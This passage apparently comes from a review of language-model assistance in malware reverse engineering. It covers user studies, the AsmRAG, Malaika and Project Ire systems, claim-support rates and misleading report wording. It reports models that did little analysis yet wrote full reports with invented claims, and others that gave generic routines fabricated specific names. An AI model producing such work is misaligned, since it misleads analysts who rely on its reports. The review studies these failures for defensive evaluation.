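A benign verdict gives even less reassurance about individual functions. AsmRAG removes library code, then calls a file malicious only if more than 15% of the remaining functions pass a threshold. If 40 of 2,000 remaining functions are malicious and the tool flags only those, the share is 2%, so AsmRAG would call the file benign and produce no explanation. Its library filter can also discard malicious code that resembles a library. In a calibration test, the filter discarded 0.5% of malicious functions at the chosen setting and nearly 9% at the loosest.

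Microsoft's test of Project Ire on hard files shows how much malware an automated system can miss. The system had the 89% precision and 26% recall described earlier, and it flagged 4% of the benign files. Together, these figures imply that about 55% of the files were malicious, and that an analyst who treated the unflagged files as benign would be wrong about half of them.

### Experiments with analysts

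The most relevant controlled experiment tested language-model assistance. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave two small programs to 48 reverse engineers, half self-described experts and half self-described novices. Each participant had an assistant for one of the programs, chosen at random. The assistant used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, and could summarise functions, rename variables and suggest vulnerabilities. Participants explained in writing how to retrieve a secret from each program, and two researchers scored the explanations out of eight.

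The main measure was points of understanding per minute. Novices improved from about 0.04 to 0.07 with the assistant, which brought them close to the experts. Experts showed no significant improvement, although many thought the assistant had helped. They worked up to 2.4 times as fast on some functions that used standard algorithms, but were much slower on two functions with custom code. Malware often contains custom code, so the gains may not extend to the parts an analyst most needs to understand.

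Assistance did not increase the number of reports containing mistakes, which was ten with it and ten without, but it did introduce a different kind of mistake. After the assistant suggested a memory-safety bug that did not exist, three participants reported it. They had spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned, so they had not accepted the suggestion without looking. One expert admitted relying too much on the assistant and said that "sometimes it caused me to miss important details".

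In the study by Basque and colleagues, the ten best performers asked the assistant about half as many questions per function as the ten worst. Names and comments that participants wrote themselves were correlated with better understanding, but those written directly by the model were not. These correlations don't establish causation, since stronger analysts may simply need fewer questions. Still, it is sensible for analysts to write their own description of a highlighted function before accepting a generated one.

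Fujii and Yamagishi (2024), in *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM*, worked with real malware but had no comparison group. Six analysts answered questions about a sample of the Babuk ransomware using GPT-4's descriptions of its functions. They rated the descriptions 3.17 out of 4 for practicality, and several thought they saved time, but the study did not measure the saving. The two analysts with the most malware analysis experience used the descriptions to check their own conclusions afterwards. Fujii and Yamagishi also cite a 2023 study by Mink and colleagues, in which poor usability and frequent false alarms discouraged security staff from adopting machine-learning tools.

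Neither experiment gave analysts a CFG with highlighted blocks. A highlight directs attention without describing the code, so it might help novices less but also be less likely to give them a specific false belief. A direct test would give analysts the same programs with real highlights, random highlights or none, and measure their correct findings, false findings and time taken. The random highlights are important because any highlight might speed up the work by giving analysts somewhere to start.

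### Language models that describe code

Language models can now do much more of the analysis themselves. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, each working alone, the two programs from Basque and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point out of seven of the ten best human participants. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while those participants took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The programs had only 26 functions each and no obfuscation, so the models may do less well on real malware.

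An analyst who receives a model's report needs to know what evidence supports each statement. Three recent systems provide that evidence in different ways.

#### AsmRAG: comparison with a known function

AsmRAG searches a collection of known functions for the ones most similar to each function in the new file. It scores the function by the share of that similarity that comes from malware:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{malware}} s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

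Here $s_j$ is the similarity of neighbour $j$. Suppose a function's five nearest neighbours have similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the first, second and fourth come from malware. The score is 2.65/4.25, or 0.62, which is below the threshold of 0.70, so AsmRAG does not flag the function.

If AsmRAG flags enough functions to call the file malicious, it picks one of them, called the anchor, that closely resembles many functions from the chosen family. A language model then receives the anchor and its closest match from that family and describes what they have in common. The analyst can open both functions and check the description.

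*AsmRAG* evaluated 500 explanations by splitting them into 2,148 claims. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each claim with the instructions in both functions. An experienced reverse engineer independently checked 200 of the claims and disagreed with the model in three cases about whether a claim was fully supported or unsupported.

| Type of claim | Number | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
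|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as registers and loops | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural, such as patterns of system calls | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioural, such as the code's role in an attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |

Overall, 2.6% of claims were unsupported, but the error rate was highest for behavioural claims, which readers of a report care about most. A "partly supported" claim was true of the *known* function but only weakly recoverable from the new one, so 18.4% of behavioural claims lacked full support in the file under analysis.

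A second check used programs whose source code was available. Of 527 references to named algorithms or constants, 11 were fabricated, typically because the model gave a generic routine a specific name, such as calling a custom hash CRC-32. An analyst who built a signature around the standard CRC-32 constants would find no matches.

A supported claim can still be weak evidence for the conclusion. In the paper's main example, the model correctly described a loop that finds Windows functions by hashing their names and linked it to the Ramnit family. Many unrelated malware families and penetration-testing tools use the same technique. If the analyst confirms the match, AsmRAG adds the function to its collection under the Ramnit label, so a mistaken confirmation could affect later attributions.

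#### Malaika: a reviewer for each claim

*Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analysing Android apps in which one language-model agent proposes behaviours and another checks them against the code. Only accepted findings go into the final report. The system also searches MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that an agent doesn't have to assign technique numbers from memory.

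The researchers checked the technique numbers for 20 apps against the techniques documented for each app's family. The figures below are averages of three runs.

| System | Correct techniques | False techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Malaika | 75 | 37 |
| Malaika without the reviewer | 78 | 40 |
| Malaika without the ATT&CK search | 45 | 97 |
| Malaika without its code-analysis tools | 42 | 121 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 |

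The reviewer removed about as many correct techniques as false ones. Most of the reliability came from the code-analysis tools and the catalogue search, so adding a reviewer to a system without them might achieve little. Malaika found only about a quarter of the documented techniques per app, while Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found about half. Malaika stops after accepting five malicious findings, so it may never have examined a behaviour that is missing from its report.

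Some of the "false" techniques were real behaviours that the family's documentation did not mention. Others were wrongly inferred from true observations. In a sample of the GolfSpy spyware, Claude Code found strings disguised with simple encodings and reported an encrypted communication channel. Malaika saw that the app requested permission to draw over other apps and reported that it captured what users typed, although no code for this was found. In both cases, an analyst who checked only that the cited evidence existed would have missed the error.

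#### Project Ire: a log of evidence

Project Ire logs what it finds in each function it examines. A separate tool checks the report's claims against this log, drawing on statements from expert reverse engineers. On a set of Windows drivers, Project Ire had 98% precision and 83% recall, much better than on the hard files. Microsoft's published error rates are for the verdicts, so they don't show how often individual statements in the reports are wrong.

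In one sample report, the system suggested that a function might be there to obstruct debugging because it triggered two software interrupts. One of these, 0x29, is also how ordinary Windows programs stop immediately after detecting memory corruption. The checking tool marked the claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler's rules. The published report kept the suggestion but added that the system could not fully validate it. A reader who copied the suggestion without that qualification would present an unsupported claim as a finding.

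### How fluent prose makes a weak highlight look like a finding

Suppose an explainer gives block C1 a score of 0.12 and every other block a score between 0.09 and 0.11. C1 ranks first, but the difference is negligible. A language model then receives C1 and writes, "This routine allocates memory in which to stage the malicious payload." C1 does allocate memory, but so do harmless programs, and nothing in the block shows that the memory is for a malicious payload. The sentence would be the same if C1 had scored 0.90, so the reader cannot tell that C1 barely outranked the other blocks.

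The wording of the prompt can make this worse. Fujii and Yamagishi told GPT-4 to act as a malware analyst and focus on suspicious parts, and one participant complained that the descriptions "forcefully linked unrelated items to malware behavior". With decompiled code, the descriptions from this prompt covered 10 of the 11 behaviours in a published analysis of the sample, only one more than those from a plain request to explain each function.

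A mistaken description can also spread. *MALSIGHT* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the model each function's summary when it describes that function's callers. This supplies useful context, but the callers' descriptions may then repeat a mistake in the summary. Generated names carry the same risk, because a function called `stage_payload` will look suspicious to the next reader even if the name was a guess.

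A long, polished report can rest on very little work. Doria and colleagues found 17 runs that earned no points for understanding. In 12 of them, all from open-weight models, the model made at most two substantive requests for information about the program but still produced a full report with invented claims. The problem was immediately visible in the log of requests. Common automatic measures of text quality might not have detected it, because they count the words that texts share. Lu and colleagues give examples in which unrelated summaries with similar wording score higher than summaries with the same meaning.

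The blind comparison suggested earlier for human readers can also test a model that writes descriptions of functions. The analyst asks the model to explain highlighted and random functions without showing it their scores. If it labels the random functions suspicious just as often as the highlighted ones, the label is not evidence of malicious behaviour. Each claim about behaviour in the final text should also cite the address of the instructions that support it, so that a colleague can check it.

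### A worked report entry

The entry below describes the nine-block example program, in which A decodes an address, B sends passwords and C is compiler startup code. The entry uses the detector scores from the earlier calculations and invented results for the other checks. The misleading version describes the same file.

| Statement | Careful entry | Misleading entry |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector did | Version 4 gave the file a malicious score of 0.95. The explainer ranked region C first. Blanking C lowered the score to 0.50, and blanking B lowered it to 0.85. No other connected group of three blocks lowered it as far as C did. | The detector is 95% certain that the file is malware because it recognised password-stealing code. |
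| What the code was confirmed to do | C matches a known compiler's startup code. In an isolated machine with a simulated server, B2 sent a test password saved in the browser to the address decoded by A. The analyst found B by tracing calls to `send`, not through the explanation. | The explanation located the malicious routine in region C, which prepares memory and launches the theft. |
| What remains unchecked | Whether the detector flags harmless programs from the same compiler. Whether the program steals from other browsers. Who controls the server, and which family the file belongs to. | The other regions received low scores and need no further review. |

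The verdict in the misleading entry is correct, and parts of the entry are true. C1 prepares memory, and C2 calls the code that steals the passwords. But C would do the same in a harmless program, and the measurements suggest that the detector relied mainly on this startup code. A score of 0.95 can be read as a 95% chance that the file is malicious only if somebody has checked that about 95% of files with such scores are malware. That percentage depends on how common malware is among the files the detector receives.

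The last line of the misleading entry could do the most damage, because colleagues who follow it would skip region B, which contains the code that steals passwords. They might then fail to reset the stolen passwords or block the server. The careful entry gives them a reason to do both, and gives the detector's maintainers a specific shortcut to test.
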